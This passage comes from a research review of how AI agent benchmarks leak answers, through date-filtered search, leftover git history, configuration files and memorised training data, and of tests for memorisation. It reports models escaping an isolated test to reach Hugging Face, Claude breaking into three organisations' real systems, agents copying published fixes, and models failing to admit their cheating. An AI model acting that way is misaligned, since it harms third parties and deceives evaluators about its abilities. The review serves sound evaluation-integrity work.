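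El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 forecasting questions with known answers, they searched Google for pages from before the question opened. They repeated the searches on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained important information from after the question opened. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

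The filters fail because a web page can change while its date stays the same. One result was a database of missile tests first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. Another was a 2016 article that didn't give away the answer itself, but the list of related stories beside it included a report of the missile launch the question was about. Other pages carried the wrong date. Some pages gave the answer away by omission, such as a supposedly old timeline of US-Iran conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

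El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leaked information affected forecasts, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A model scored 0.24 when it saw only clean pages and 0.11 when it saw pages that leaked important information. This comparison used 93 questions for which the search had turned up the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, and its ratings exactly matched those of human annotators only 76% of the time. Even so, these errors are too small to make date filters a reliable safeguard. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead, although they didn't test one.

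Vulnerability pages probably have the same problem. If somebody updates an old page about a flaw with a link to a working exploit, a date filter may still treat the page as old.

### When "offline" is wrong

Cutting off internet access should stop an agent from looking up answers, but evaluators can be mistaken about whether they have done so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests run with an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly thinking that they were part of the exercise.

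The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026, but neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July. A claim in May that these tests were offline would therefore have been wrong, even though the people making it would have believed it.

Anthropic doesn't report that Claude looked up any answers, and the scenarios were fictional, so there was no real incident to look up. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and counted six that involved break-ins to real systems. That figure doesn't include runs that only had an open connection or used one to search the web. The finding therefore shows that an "offline" label can be false, but it doesn't show that any score was too high.

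An agent may escape even a properly sealed environment. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test on CyberGym, the benchmark of recorded software flaws. The models had exploited a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face also hosts many benchmarks, and CAISI's *Background* to its log review notes that performance dropped by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to the site.

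### Traces left in the environment

An offline agent can still find the answer if a copy is stored on its machine. The best-documented case is code history. Programmers use a tool called Git to store every version of a project, so the builders of a bug-repair test can easily restore the code to how it was just before the fix. If they forget to delete the later versions, the agent can look up the fix in its own container.

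This happened in a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the software that prepared the tasks had removed the later history from Python projects but not from the others. Some task descriptions also included the reference number of the eventual fix, which an agent could search for. *Claw-SWE-Bench* retested eight models on the 300 tasks after deleting the later history. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. A 2-point drop could easily be luck, but luck alone would have raised some scores, and none of the eight models improved.

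*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public containers for SWE-bench Pro, another bug-repair test, can also retain later history. Using only bugs from after the cutoff would not prevent this leak.

Simulated networks can also leak answers through their set-up files. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. A range built from a real breach has similar files, which may contain planted passwords or the location of the target data.

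Blocking one way to find a published fix leaves the others open. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) saw agents search the web for a bug's reference number and copy the published fix, and they warn that the same fix may be in the project's history. They argue that a success rate is meaningful only relative to the information the agent had. This applies even to information that nobody would call a leak, such as how to build and test a project. In their tests on 112 old bugs, giving the agent that information raised the share of C and C++ repairs that stopped the crash by about 20%.

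### How much a transcript can settle

Transcripts are better evidence of look-up and leftover traces than of recall. For *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds where a flag first appears in a transcript and checks whether the agent had exploited the target by then. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models at CTF challenges. Depending on the benchmark, 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed a visible exploit.

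In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, which is where a memorised flag would show up. Human reviewers concluded that the agent had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled 9. Of the other three, one had leaked from the material the agent was given, one was a guess and one was unclear.

The count of nine is small, but it includes only recall of the flag itself. An agent that remembered a whole walkthrough and carried out each step would produce a visible exploit, and the system would class the result as genuine. Sonnet 4.5's attack on the simulated Equifax network would probably pass this check too, even though the model may well have written its exploit from memory. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), which presents a different audit of information gained during a test, acknowledges the same limit, that a run with no leaked information still reflects whatever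 the model learned in training.

Reading the transcript is a better way to check whether an agent cheated than asking it afterwards. In AISI's tests, models didn't reliably report their cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for its published results, and says that to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes undetected cheating.

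### What a published result should disclose

Few published scores come with enough detail to check all three routes. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it learned this only by reading transcripts that the others had posted. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends several disclosures, and the other cases above suggest more. A reader would want to know:

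1. The model's training cutoff and the date of each main part of the incident record, including the flaw, the patch, the reports and the release of the test itself. When developers gave no cutoff, Wu and colleagues had to assume one three months before the model's release.
2. What the agent could reach on the internet, and how the evaluators confirmed it. "Offline except for installing software" needs explaining, because one way o3 obtained later code was by installing the newest version of the program it was meant to fix.
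3. What the builders removed from the environment. Deleting later history is safer than forbidding the agent to look at it.
4. The rules the agent received, and what happened to runs that broke them. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up any further details of the flaw. The new ones allow the agent to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would, but not to look up analyses or exploits.
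5. The transcripts or, if the evaluators can't release them, the configuration of the test and the method they used to look for cheating. Public transcripts allowed outsiders to go back and assess how the history leak had affected SWE-bench scores.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) takes only two paragraphs to explain what its agents could look up. It states that agents could not fetch web pages, notes that this may have hidden useful context from them, and explains that some successful runs counted as failures if the agent had used either of two commands for viewing project history. This is enough for a reader to see what the policy covers and that it might miss an agent that reached the history some other way.

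Evaluators can also plant canaries in advance, as Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend. These are random hidden values that an honest agent has no reason to see. If one appears in the agent's output, the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have, and the score is not trustworthy. They also suggest recording, from outside the agent's environment, which files and tools it uses, so that evaluators don't have to rely on the agent's own account.

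Training is the hardest of the three routes to document, because evaluators outside the company that developed the model usually can't see the training data, and a cutoff date is a poor substitute. But they can test the model's recall, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified.

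## Asking the model what it remembers of the case

The most direct test of recall leaves out the environment, so the model has no files to read and nothing to run. Evaluators give it the name of a case or a fragment of its record, such as a task number or a sentence from a bug report, and ask it to supply the rest. If the answer contains a correct detail that wasn't in the question, the model either learned that detail in training or guessed it, so a good version of the test makes a correct guess unlikely.

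### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI grew suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible. Many of the benchmark's hardest tasks are hard because they are flawed. Software engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, as with the Pylint task described earlier, the hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned. Even a very good agent will usually fail such a task if it works only from the description.

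The Django bug mentioned earlier shows how memory gets around this. GPT-5.2 noted that its copy of the code might predate the parameter it remembered, "edit_only", and decided to add it. Django introduced the parameter in version 4.1, one of the two versions the model had named. A programmer could conceivably choose the same name by chance, but not the version number as well. This is the clearest evidence in the audit that recall contributed to a solution, because the remembered detail appears in the reasoning and the tests required it.

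To find out how far the problem went, OpenAI had one model interrogate three others about every task in the benchmark:

1. GPT-5, the prober, received the task's ID, its description, the gold patch and the hidden tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried to draw the same information out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change the instructions, the question and the prefill (opening words that the model has to continue as if it had written them), and it could build on whatever had worked so far.
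3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, from "none" to "strong".
4. For every "strong" case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. People reviewed the "strong" examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced the gold patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each model, and some are more convincing than others.

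The Gemini example is the strongest. The question contained only the task's ID, but Gemini's answer included the fault (usernames could end in a line break), the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change, which nobody could work out from an ID.

GPT-5.2 received the case's ID and a hint that something in Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines that the fix had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines earlier in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Its version would reject some logins that the real fix accepts. The hint comes close to stating the repair, so only the password check is hard to explain as a guess.

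The Opus 4.5 example is the Astropy comment described earlier, together with the four lines of code below it. The fix deleted this text, so an agent working on the bug could read it in the unfixed file. The recitation proves that Opus 4.5 had memorized text from the old file. It is much weaker evidence that the model had memorized the fix, especially because the question described the behavior that the fix removed.

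OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the audit shows that contamination reached models from three companies, but not how much of any model's score depended on it. OpenAI still concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, and stopped reporting scores. The share of flawed tasks supports this conclusion. About 16% of the benchmark is flawed, so a model could hardly score above 84% without luck or prior exposure to the tasks. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room for gains from capability alone.

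OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same interrogation had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Broken tasks are a separate problem from contamination, but the two are connected because tests that require unstated details favor models that remember them. The best model scores 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so it must be passing some of the broken tasks. Memory, lenient tests and lucky guesses are all possible explanations.

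### Grading recall task by task

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) gives the kind of count that OpenAI left out. Its probers were human experts, who split each bug report in SWE-bench Verified into small pieces of meaning and ordered them from broad to specific. The model first saw the task's ID and a few of the broadest pieces. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the hidden solution and looked for correct details it had not yet been given. They then either revealed more of the report or stopped revealing it and pressed the model for something more concrete.

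The experts sorted the results into four grades:

| Grade | What the model supplied without having been told |
|---|---|
| No valid recall | Nothing specific to the task |
| File or symbol | The names of the files or functions that the fix affects |
| Repair logic | The central idea of the fix |
| Patch or test | Actual lines of the fix, or details of the hidden tests |

The four models tested were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each of them, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% reached the patch or test grade.

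The 18% is the firmer figure. Django is one of the most widely used programs of its kind, and a model that knows how its code is organised can often name the file that must contain a given fault, even if it has never seen the fix. The central idea of a fix may also be obvious once the experts have revealed most of the bug report. Chen and colleagues ran this experiment only on SWE-bench Verified. Without a run on bugs the models could not have seen, we can't tell how often the experts would have counted a good guess as recall.

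*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gives a rough idea of the size of that problem. It found that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, and up to 53% of the time for code from outside it (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, cited in Song's *Cross-Context Verification*, 2026). The gap suggests real recall. But a model that can name the right file in about half of the outside cases can earn the file grade without having memorised the task.

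### Solving the same task in separate sessions

Song looks for memorised answers without asking the model what it remembers. The model solves the same task several times, each time in a fresh conversation. Song assumes that a memorised answer will be the same every time, while a reasoned one will vary, because there are usually several ways to fix a bug and language models are slightly unpredictable even at their most repeatable setting.

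Song combines three measurements into a contamination score:

*score = 0.5 × similarity to the gold patch + 0.3 × similarity of the answers to one another + 0.2 × consistency*

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of the answers' similarity to the gold patch. Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

The experiment gave Claude Opus 4.6 five attempts at each of nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, including the three from OpenAI's published examples. On each of the two Django tasks, its five answers were identical to the last character and very close to the gold patch. It saw only the bug report, wrote no analysis and finished in about five seconds, compared with about 18 seconds on tasks it reasoned about. In separate runs on the actual code, its patches for the two Django tasks passed the tests in all ten attempts, while it failed all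 35 attempts at the other seven tasks.

The Astropy task that had been labelled contaminated for Opus 4.5 showed no sign of contamination with Opus 4.6, which analysed the problem and wrote five different solutions. Song counts the earlier label as a false positive and reports that one in three of the prior contamination labels was false. But the two tests used different models and measured different things. Opus 4.5 recited old code that the fix removed, while Opus 4.6 had to write a fix. A model could easily recite the old code without knowing the fix.

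Song also reports a perfect separation between contaminated and clean tasks, but the groups had changed since the experiment began. The Astropy task suspected of contamination had moved to the clean group because of its results. Another task, chosen for its faulty tests, had moved to the contaminated group because Opus 4.6 gave nearly the same wrong answer five times. It isn't surprising that the results separate the groups well if they were also used to assign tasks to them. Song acknowledges that nine tasks and one model are too few to generalise from, and that one of the signals was checked on the same data that suggested it.

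The method has a deeper weakness with simple bugs. If there is only one sensible repair, a model that works it out afresh each time will match the gold patch every time. The formula then gives the maximum score of 1, as it would for perfect recall. Both Django fixes are tiny. One adds two lines, and the other changes the end of a text pattern in two places. Recall is still likely for these two because models had already reproduced them in OpenAI's interrogation, and because Opus 4.6 wrote patches that fitted the surrounding code without having seen it.

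### Measuring overlap with the reference

Evaluators can also let the agent do the task normally and compare its final output with the original human work. This doesn't require questioning the agent separately, and it measures the behaviour that produced the score.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, compared successful solutions with the gold patch on tasks in which an agent reorganises existing code without changing what it does. For each solution, they divided the number of added lines it shared with the gold patch by the number of distinct added lines in the two combined (Jaccard similarity). The average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For tasks in which agents write new tests, it was about 0.1. They found no clear evidence of memorisation, since a model that recited solutions would produce a cluster of scores near 1.

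The overlap in the reorganising tasks is larger than the third to a half of added lines that Raghavendra and colleagues describe. If two patches are equally long, a similarity of 0.51 means they share about two-thirds of their lines, and 0.35 means about half. This overlap doesn't have to come from memory, because an agent that moves old code to a new file will add the same lines as a human who does so. Raghavendra and colleagues accept that their check can't prove the absence of contamination. They also note that Anthropic now screens three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and leaves out the flagged tasks when it reports its main scores.

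Overlap is much more revealing when the work is long. In Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, an agent receives a written specification and an empty folder and has to build a complete program, with no internet access. Each of the 186 tasks is based on a public project, typically with thousands of lines of code, which the agent never sees. Ding and colleagues cut the agent's code and the original into every possible run of 12 consecutive tokens, where a token is a small unit of code such as a name or a bracket. They then calculated:

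*containment = 12-token runs in the agent's code that also occur in the original ÷ all 12-token runs in the agent's code*

A containment of 100% would mean the agent wrote nothing of its own longer than a few tokens. The table shows the five models that exceeded 50% on any task, and GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Model | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Tasks solved, on average |
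|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 | 51.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 0 | 0 | 61.2% |

Two programmers working separately from the same specification would not produce programs that agree this closely, so the highest figures almost certainly reflect recall. Yet recall raised the scores only slightly. Opus 5's solve rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on tasks with over 50% containment than on its other tasks. Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher, and Fable 5's was slightly lower. Each model had only 24 to 30 such tasks, so even the largest gap amounts to two or three tasks. Leaving those tasks out would lower Opus 5's overall score by only about 1.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of copying and still scored higher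 than Opus 4.8.

One reason may be that Ding and colleagues wrote new tests and a new specification for every task. A program that a model recites from memory follows the original project, which may differ from the specification. In SWE-bench, the hidden tests come from the original fix, so a model that recites that fix will pass them.

The results for security flaws are more worrying. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 300 recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It measures how similar the agents' patches are to the developers' own, ignoring comments and the wording of messages but considering the code around each change. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were close enough to count as memorised. The figure was 11% when the same models saw only the faulty piece of code, without tools or the rest of the project.

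Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model retrieve what it has memorised. A simpler possibility is that the context helps the agent work out the correct repair, because it can read the whole project, run it and see where it crashes. Correct repairs to the same flaw tend to look alike. In the paper's own example, the developer and the agent added the same boundary check in the same place, where a careful programmer might well put it. The 25% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of copied patches.

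### How these tests can mislead

A model may remember a case without benefiting from the memory. Chen and colleagues found evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks for GPT-5.1, but the model solved only 44.6% of the benchmark, so it failed at least a fifth of all tasks despite showing some recall of them. They also ran Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, and it solved 56.7%. Subtracting every "leaked" task from a model's score would remove many tasks on which memory had made no difference.

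A probe may supply a cue that the agent never gets. *SWE-bench* task IDs are good prompts for memory, but an agent fixing a bug may see only the report and the code. The direction of the question matters too. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025), ChatGPT received 100 real security advisories and named the right CVE number for 94 of them. But when it first wrote an advisory from a CVE number and later had to name the number from its own text, it was right only 1% of the time. To remove such cues, *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves CVE numbers out of its tasks and gives each workspace a random name. Incalmo's instructions don't mention Equifax either, so a probe that names Equifax would measure what a model can say about the breach, not whether an agent recognises the network it is working on.

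The opposite error is to miss recall that did help. With "edit_only", recall helped even though GPT-5.2 recited nothing. A model may also decline to reproduce a text or an exploit because its developer trained it to, or deny knowing an outcome that it can state when asked another way. A test for exact text can also miss recall because of trivial differences. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model could predict the next five tokens of a repaired file. They describe a case where Llama 3.1 wrote the right code but added a line break, which counted as a miss.

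Code is also easy to guess, because programmers write the same things over and over. Ramos and colleagues ran their measure on projects from 2024 that the models had probably never seen, and the models still predicted the next five tokens correctly 47% to 48% of the time. Most recall tests lack this baseline. Compared with it, a result of 50% is unremarkable, but the 82% that an older model, codegen-multi, reached on a well-known set of Java bugs is strong evidence of memorisation.

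A prober that has the answer may reveal it. GPT-5 had the gold patch for all 15 turns, and each failed question was an incentive to hint more. OpenAI's second judge is meant to catch hints that reveal too much, but it is also a language model, and "too much" is a matter of opinion, as the GPT-5.2 example shows. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by showing the model only the bug report. Their method still reveals more of the report each round, so a detail the model supplies in the first round is better evidence of recall than the same detail supplied in the last.

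Finally, an agent can benefit from memory even if its repair shares little wording with the original. Finding a fault is often harder than repairing it, and an agent that remembers which function was at fault can go straight there and write its own repair. It would pass the checks in *SWE Atlas* and *E2E-SWE* but skip much of the work that the task was supposed to measure. The file grade used by Chen and colleagues is meant to catch this sort of recall, though it also counts some guesses as recall.

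### Does a working exploit rule out recall?

Some evaluators argue that recall matters less if the agent has to produce something that works. Lee and Brumley (2026) make this case most fully in *ExploitBench*. Their benchmark has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the patch for each flaw and tries to use the flaw to take control of the program, and a grader checks 16 stages along the way. Write-ups of these flaws are public, so the models may have learned from them.

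Lee and Brumley's main safeguard is a grader that changes the program's memory layout and the secret values involved, and gives credit only if the agent's exploit works in all three rounds. An exploit that uses a copied memory address will fail. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. They claim that their way of awarding credit "does not reward" recall, but not that they have proved the models recalled nothing.

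That claim holds for recalled values but not for recalled methods. A good published exploit works out the addresses afresh on each run, so an agent that had memorised one could reproduce it and pass every round. The 429 failures don't show that the grader caught agents reciting write-ups, either, because Lee and Brumley describe the addresses as leaked or guessed, and their typical example, 12345678, looks like a placeholder. The simulated Equifax breach also required a working exploit, and Sonnet 4.5's exploit for the Struts flaw worked on the live server even though the model had probably learned it from public copies.

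Randomisation is still worthwhile because it stops a model from succeeding by repeating a memorised flag or password, the crudest kind of recall. A success then reflects a real ability to exploit that flaw, though it doesn't show where the ability came from.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence on that point. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not public at the time, gained full control through 18 of the 41 flaws. It usually took between 110 and 200 turns and passed through the intermediate stages in order, which looks more like building an exploit than reciting one. In one case it used a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed in private and rejected as too complex to carry out reliably. Nobody had published that route, so the model couldn't easily have remembered it. Lee and Brumley conclude that the agents recalled general patterns for exploiting a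 type of flaw, as a human specialist would. The published behaviour fits that reading, although they didn't first ask the models what they knew about each flaw.

### Few probes reach beyond code

Nearly all of this evidence comes from code, and most of it from bug repair. OpenAI, Song, and Chen and colleagues all tested the same benchmark, and Song reused OpenAI's examples, so their results support one another less than results from independent studies would.

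There seems to be no published probe of the same kind for named breaches, outages or threat reports. The nearest equivalent is the test in which ChatGPT matched advisories to CVE numbers. That test is narrow, because a model can name a flaw from its description without knowing how to exploit it, and the 94% result is evidence of recall only if the advisories didn't contain the numbers. The same work shows that a model can confidently invent such details. When ChatGPT was given 100 advisories that it had earlier made up from fake CVE numbers, 90% of the numbers it gave in reply didn't exist. Anyone who probes a model about an incident would therefore have to check each answer against the record rather than treat fluent detail as evidence of memory.

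A breach is harder to probe than a bug because, as noted earlier, it has no single reference text. Any current model can presumably tell the story of the Equifax breach, so asking for it would reveal little. It would be more useful to ask for details an agent could act on, such as a working exploit for the Struts flaw. But developers have good reasons to train models not to give out such details in conversation, and a refusal wouldn't show whether the model remembers them.

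Builders of benchmarks can put a canary string, a unique run of random characters, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on those files. These strings differ from the canaries described earlier, which catch an agent during the test. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly by canary strings and that builders protect published test data with passwords.

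In an incident-based environment, a canary string protects only what the builders made, such as the network layout, the planted passwords and the reference solution. The House committee's report on Equifax and the many descriptions of the Struts flaw have no canary string, and they were meant to be widely read. A model can therefore pass a canary check on the simulation and still have been trained on the published accounts of the breach.

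## Comparing incidents by date and by publicity

Evaluators can also look for recall without questioning the model, by comparing its results on different incidents. A model can't have learned the record of an incident that became public after its training data ended. If the model succeeds through recall, it should do better on incidents published before its training cutoff than on equally difficult ones published later.

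The size of any gap also indicates how much a model relied on the record. If a model succeeds on 60% of older cases and 45% of newer ones that are just as hard, about a quarter of its successes on the older cases depended on the record. The 45% is then the better guide to how it would do on an unrecorded case.

For each incident, evaluators need only the date, not training data or a reference text, so this comparison could in principle work for breaches as well as bugs. But it requires dozens of comparable cases on each side of the cutoff, so the main published comparisons use recorded software flaws, which are plentiful.

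### CyberGym before and after the cutoff

CyberGym's 1,507 flaws became public between January 2017 and April 2025, some before and some after many models' cutoffs. Wang and colleagues split the flaws at each model's cutoff for the four models with more than 50 flaws disclosed after it. The last column of the table shows how many successes to expect on flaws disclosed after the cutoff if the date made no difference.

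| Model | Reproduced before the cutoff | Reproduced after the cutoff | Later successes predicted by the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 8.8 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 3.4 |

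None of the differences is statistically significant. Three of the models reproduced almost exactly as many later flaws as their earlier rates predict. GPT-4.1 reproduced 8, over 40% fewer than the roughly 14 its earlier rate predicts. Recall could explain that drop, but with so few successes, so could chance (p = 0.13). o4-mini was tested on the same 142 later flaws and did no worse on them than on the earlier ones, but four successes are too few to show much.

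Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited impact. That fairly describes the averages, but the scores are so low that a small gap in percentage points could be a large share of the successes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 95% interval for the change after the cutoff runs from a rise of about 9 points to a drop of about 5. A true drop of 5 points would mean recall accounted for roughly two-fifths of its earlier successes.

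The two groups also came from different sources. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of the flaws from an existing collection that ends in July 2024 and gathered the 139 newer ones themselves. They checked the quality of both groups, but a difference in difficulty between them could have hidden an effect of recall or looked like one.

They also ran GPT-4.1 without any description of the flaw. Memory might help most here, because the agent has no other guide to where the flaw is. In this setting, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and the same share of the later ones (5 of 142). The counts are again very small, but they show no sign of recall.

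### The argument from low scores

Wang and colleagues' second argument against recall was that reproducing a flaw takes complex reasoning that nobody publishes. They wrote that the low scores of every agent confirmed that models could not simply retrieve the answer. The best result was 22.0%, for GPT-5 with high reasoning on a sample of 300 flaws.

The argument was weak even then, because a low average doesn't show how the agent achieved its few successes, which could all have been cases it remembered. Scores on tasks of this kind are also no longer low, so the argument can't rule out recall in newer models. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, built an agent that reproduced 56 of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, reproduced 112 of 200 CVEs. Both agents received more information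 than CyberGym's main task gives, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 22%.

CyberGym's date comparison has also become outdated. The newest of the benchmark's 1,507 flaws became public on 21 April 2025. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. Every flaw in the set predates these cutoffs, so there is no later group to compare. The reassuring result of the 2025 comparison therefore doesn't extend to good CyberGym scores from newer models.

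### Flaws in the Linux kernel

The flaws Pu and colleagues chose are closer to famous breaches than most of CyberGym's. They come from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating working attacks on the kernel, and many have a public write-up with the exploit's code. The agent starts from the patch that fixed the flaw, builds the kernel as it stood just before the patch, and tries to write a program that crashes it. The agent has no internet access, so any help from the write-ups has to come through training.

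Pu and colleagues tested two models, both with a cutoff of 30 September 2024. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest reasoning setting, reproduced 34 of the 58 flaws patched before that date (58.6%) and 22 of the 42 patched after it (52.4%). GPT-5.1 Codex, at a medium setting, reproduced 28 of the 58 earlier flaws (48.3%) and 19 of the 42 later ones (45.2%). Both models reproduced a larger share of the earlier flaws, as expected if they relied on recall, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.55 and p = 0.84).

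They also checked whether the flaws on one side of the cutoff were harder to reproduce. Some kernel flaws are race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, and these are much harder to trigger. The stronger model reproduced 29% of them and 64% of the rest. Race conditions made up 24% of the flaws on each side of the cutoff, so they can't explain the result. The main types of memory error were also spread evenly between the two groups.

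In the simulated Equifax breach, Sonnet 4.5's exploit worked at the first attempt, as a memorised one would. In the kernel study, however, the stronger model succeeded with the first program it compiled in six cases, three of which were patched after the cutoff. For the weaker model it was three of ten. Agents can therefore succeed at the first attempt on a flaw whose write-up they have never seen, at least if they have the patch. This makes Sonnet 4.5's first-attempt success slightly weaker evidence of recall, though it had no patch to work from.

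### What "not significant" leaves open

Pu and colleagues' data don't support as firm a conclusion as theirs that success is "not sensitive to" knowledge cutoff dates. A p-value of 0.55 means that if the date made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. It doesn't mean that the date has no effect, or that there is a 55% chance of no effect.

An interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. Pu and colleagues don't report one, but their counts are enough to work it out. For the stronger model the observed gap is 0.586 − 0.524 = 0.062. The usual approximation then gives:

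*standard error = √(0.586 × 0.414 ÷ 58 + 0.524 × 0.476 ÷ 42) ≈ 0.101*

*95% interval = 0.062 ± 1.96 × 0.101, or about −0.135 to +0.26*

So the true gap could be anywhere from about −14 to +26 percentage points. The study can't rule out a gap of zero, which would mean that recall of the record added nothing, or a gap of 26 points, which would mean that recall accounted for nearly half of the 34 successes on older flaws. If the gap were 26 points, the 58.6% success rate would greatly overstate performance on unrecorded flaws. The interval for the weaker model is just as wide, from about −17 to +23 points.

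A study of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 28 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Pu and colleagues would have needed around 1,000 flaws on each side of the cutoff to have the same 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points. KernelCTF had released 116 cases in total when they collected their data.

Chance also affects individual results more than the date does. When Pu and colleagues ran the stronger model a second time, it reproduced 52 of the 100 flaws, compared with 56 in the first run. It reproduced 11 flaws only in the first run and 7 only in the second, so 18 outcomes changed even though the model and the flaws were the same.

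### An older group that was harder by selection

He and colleagues compared CVEs by year of disclosure and found the opposite pattern. Their system, TAILOR, reproduced 35 of 78 CVEs from 2024 or earlier (44.9%), 47 of 73 from 2025 (64.4%) and 30 of 49 from 2026 (61.2%). They describe this as stable performance after the training cutoff. Taken at face value, the results are better than stable, since the model did worst on the oldest flaws, which it had the most opportunity to learn.

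The most likely reason is how they chose the cases. They took 89 of the 200 from the test set of an earlier system, CVE-GENIE, which had failed on 79 of them, and collected the other 111 themselves. TAILOR reproduced 47% of the first set and 63% of the second. The first set also has more flaws outside web applications (35%, compared with 11% in the second), and TAILOR does worse on those.

He and colleagues don't break the yearly results down by source, but some of the breakdown follows from their totals. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built CVE-GENIE and tested it on CVEs published up to May 2025, so none of the 89 borrowed cases can date from 2026. All 49 of the 2026 cases must then be among the 111 that He and colleagues collected, which leaves 62 of their own cases from earlier years. TAILOR reproduced 70 of the 111, including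 30 from 2026, so it must have reproduced 40 of these 62:

| Group | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Cases borrowed from CVE-GENIE, all from before 2026 | 42 of 89 (47%) |
| Own cases from before 2026 | 40 of 62 (65%) |
| Own cases from 2026 | 30 of 49 (61%) |

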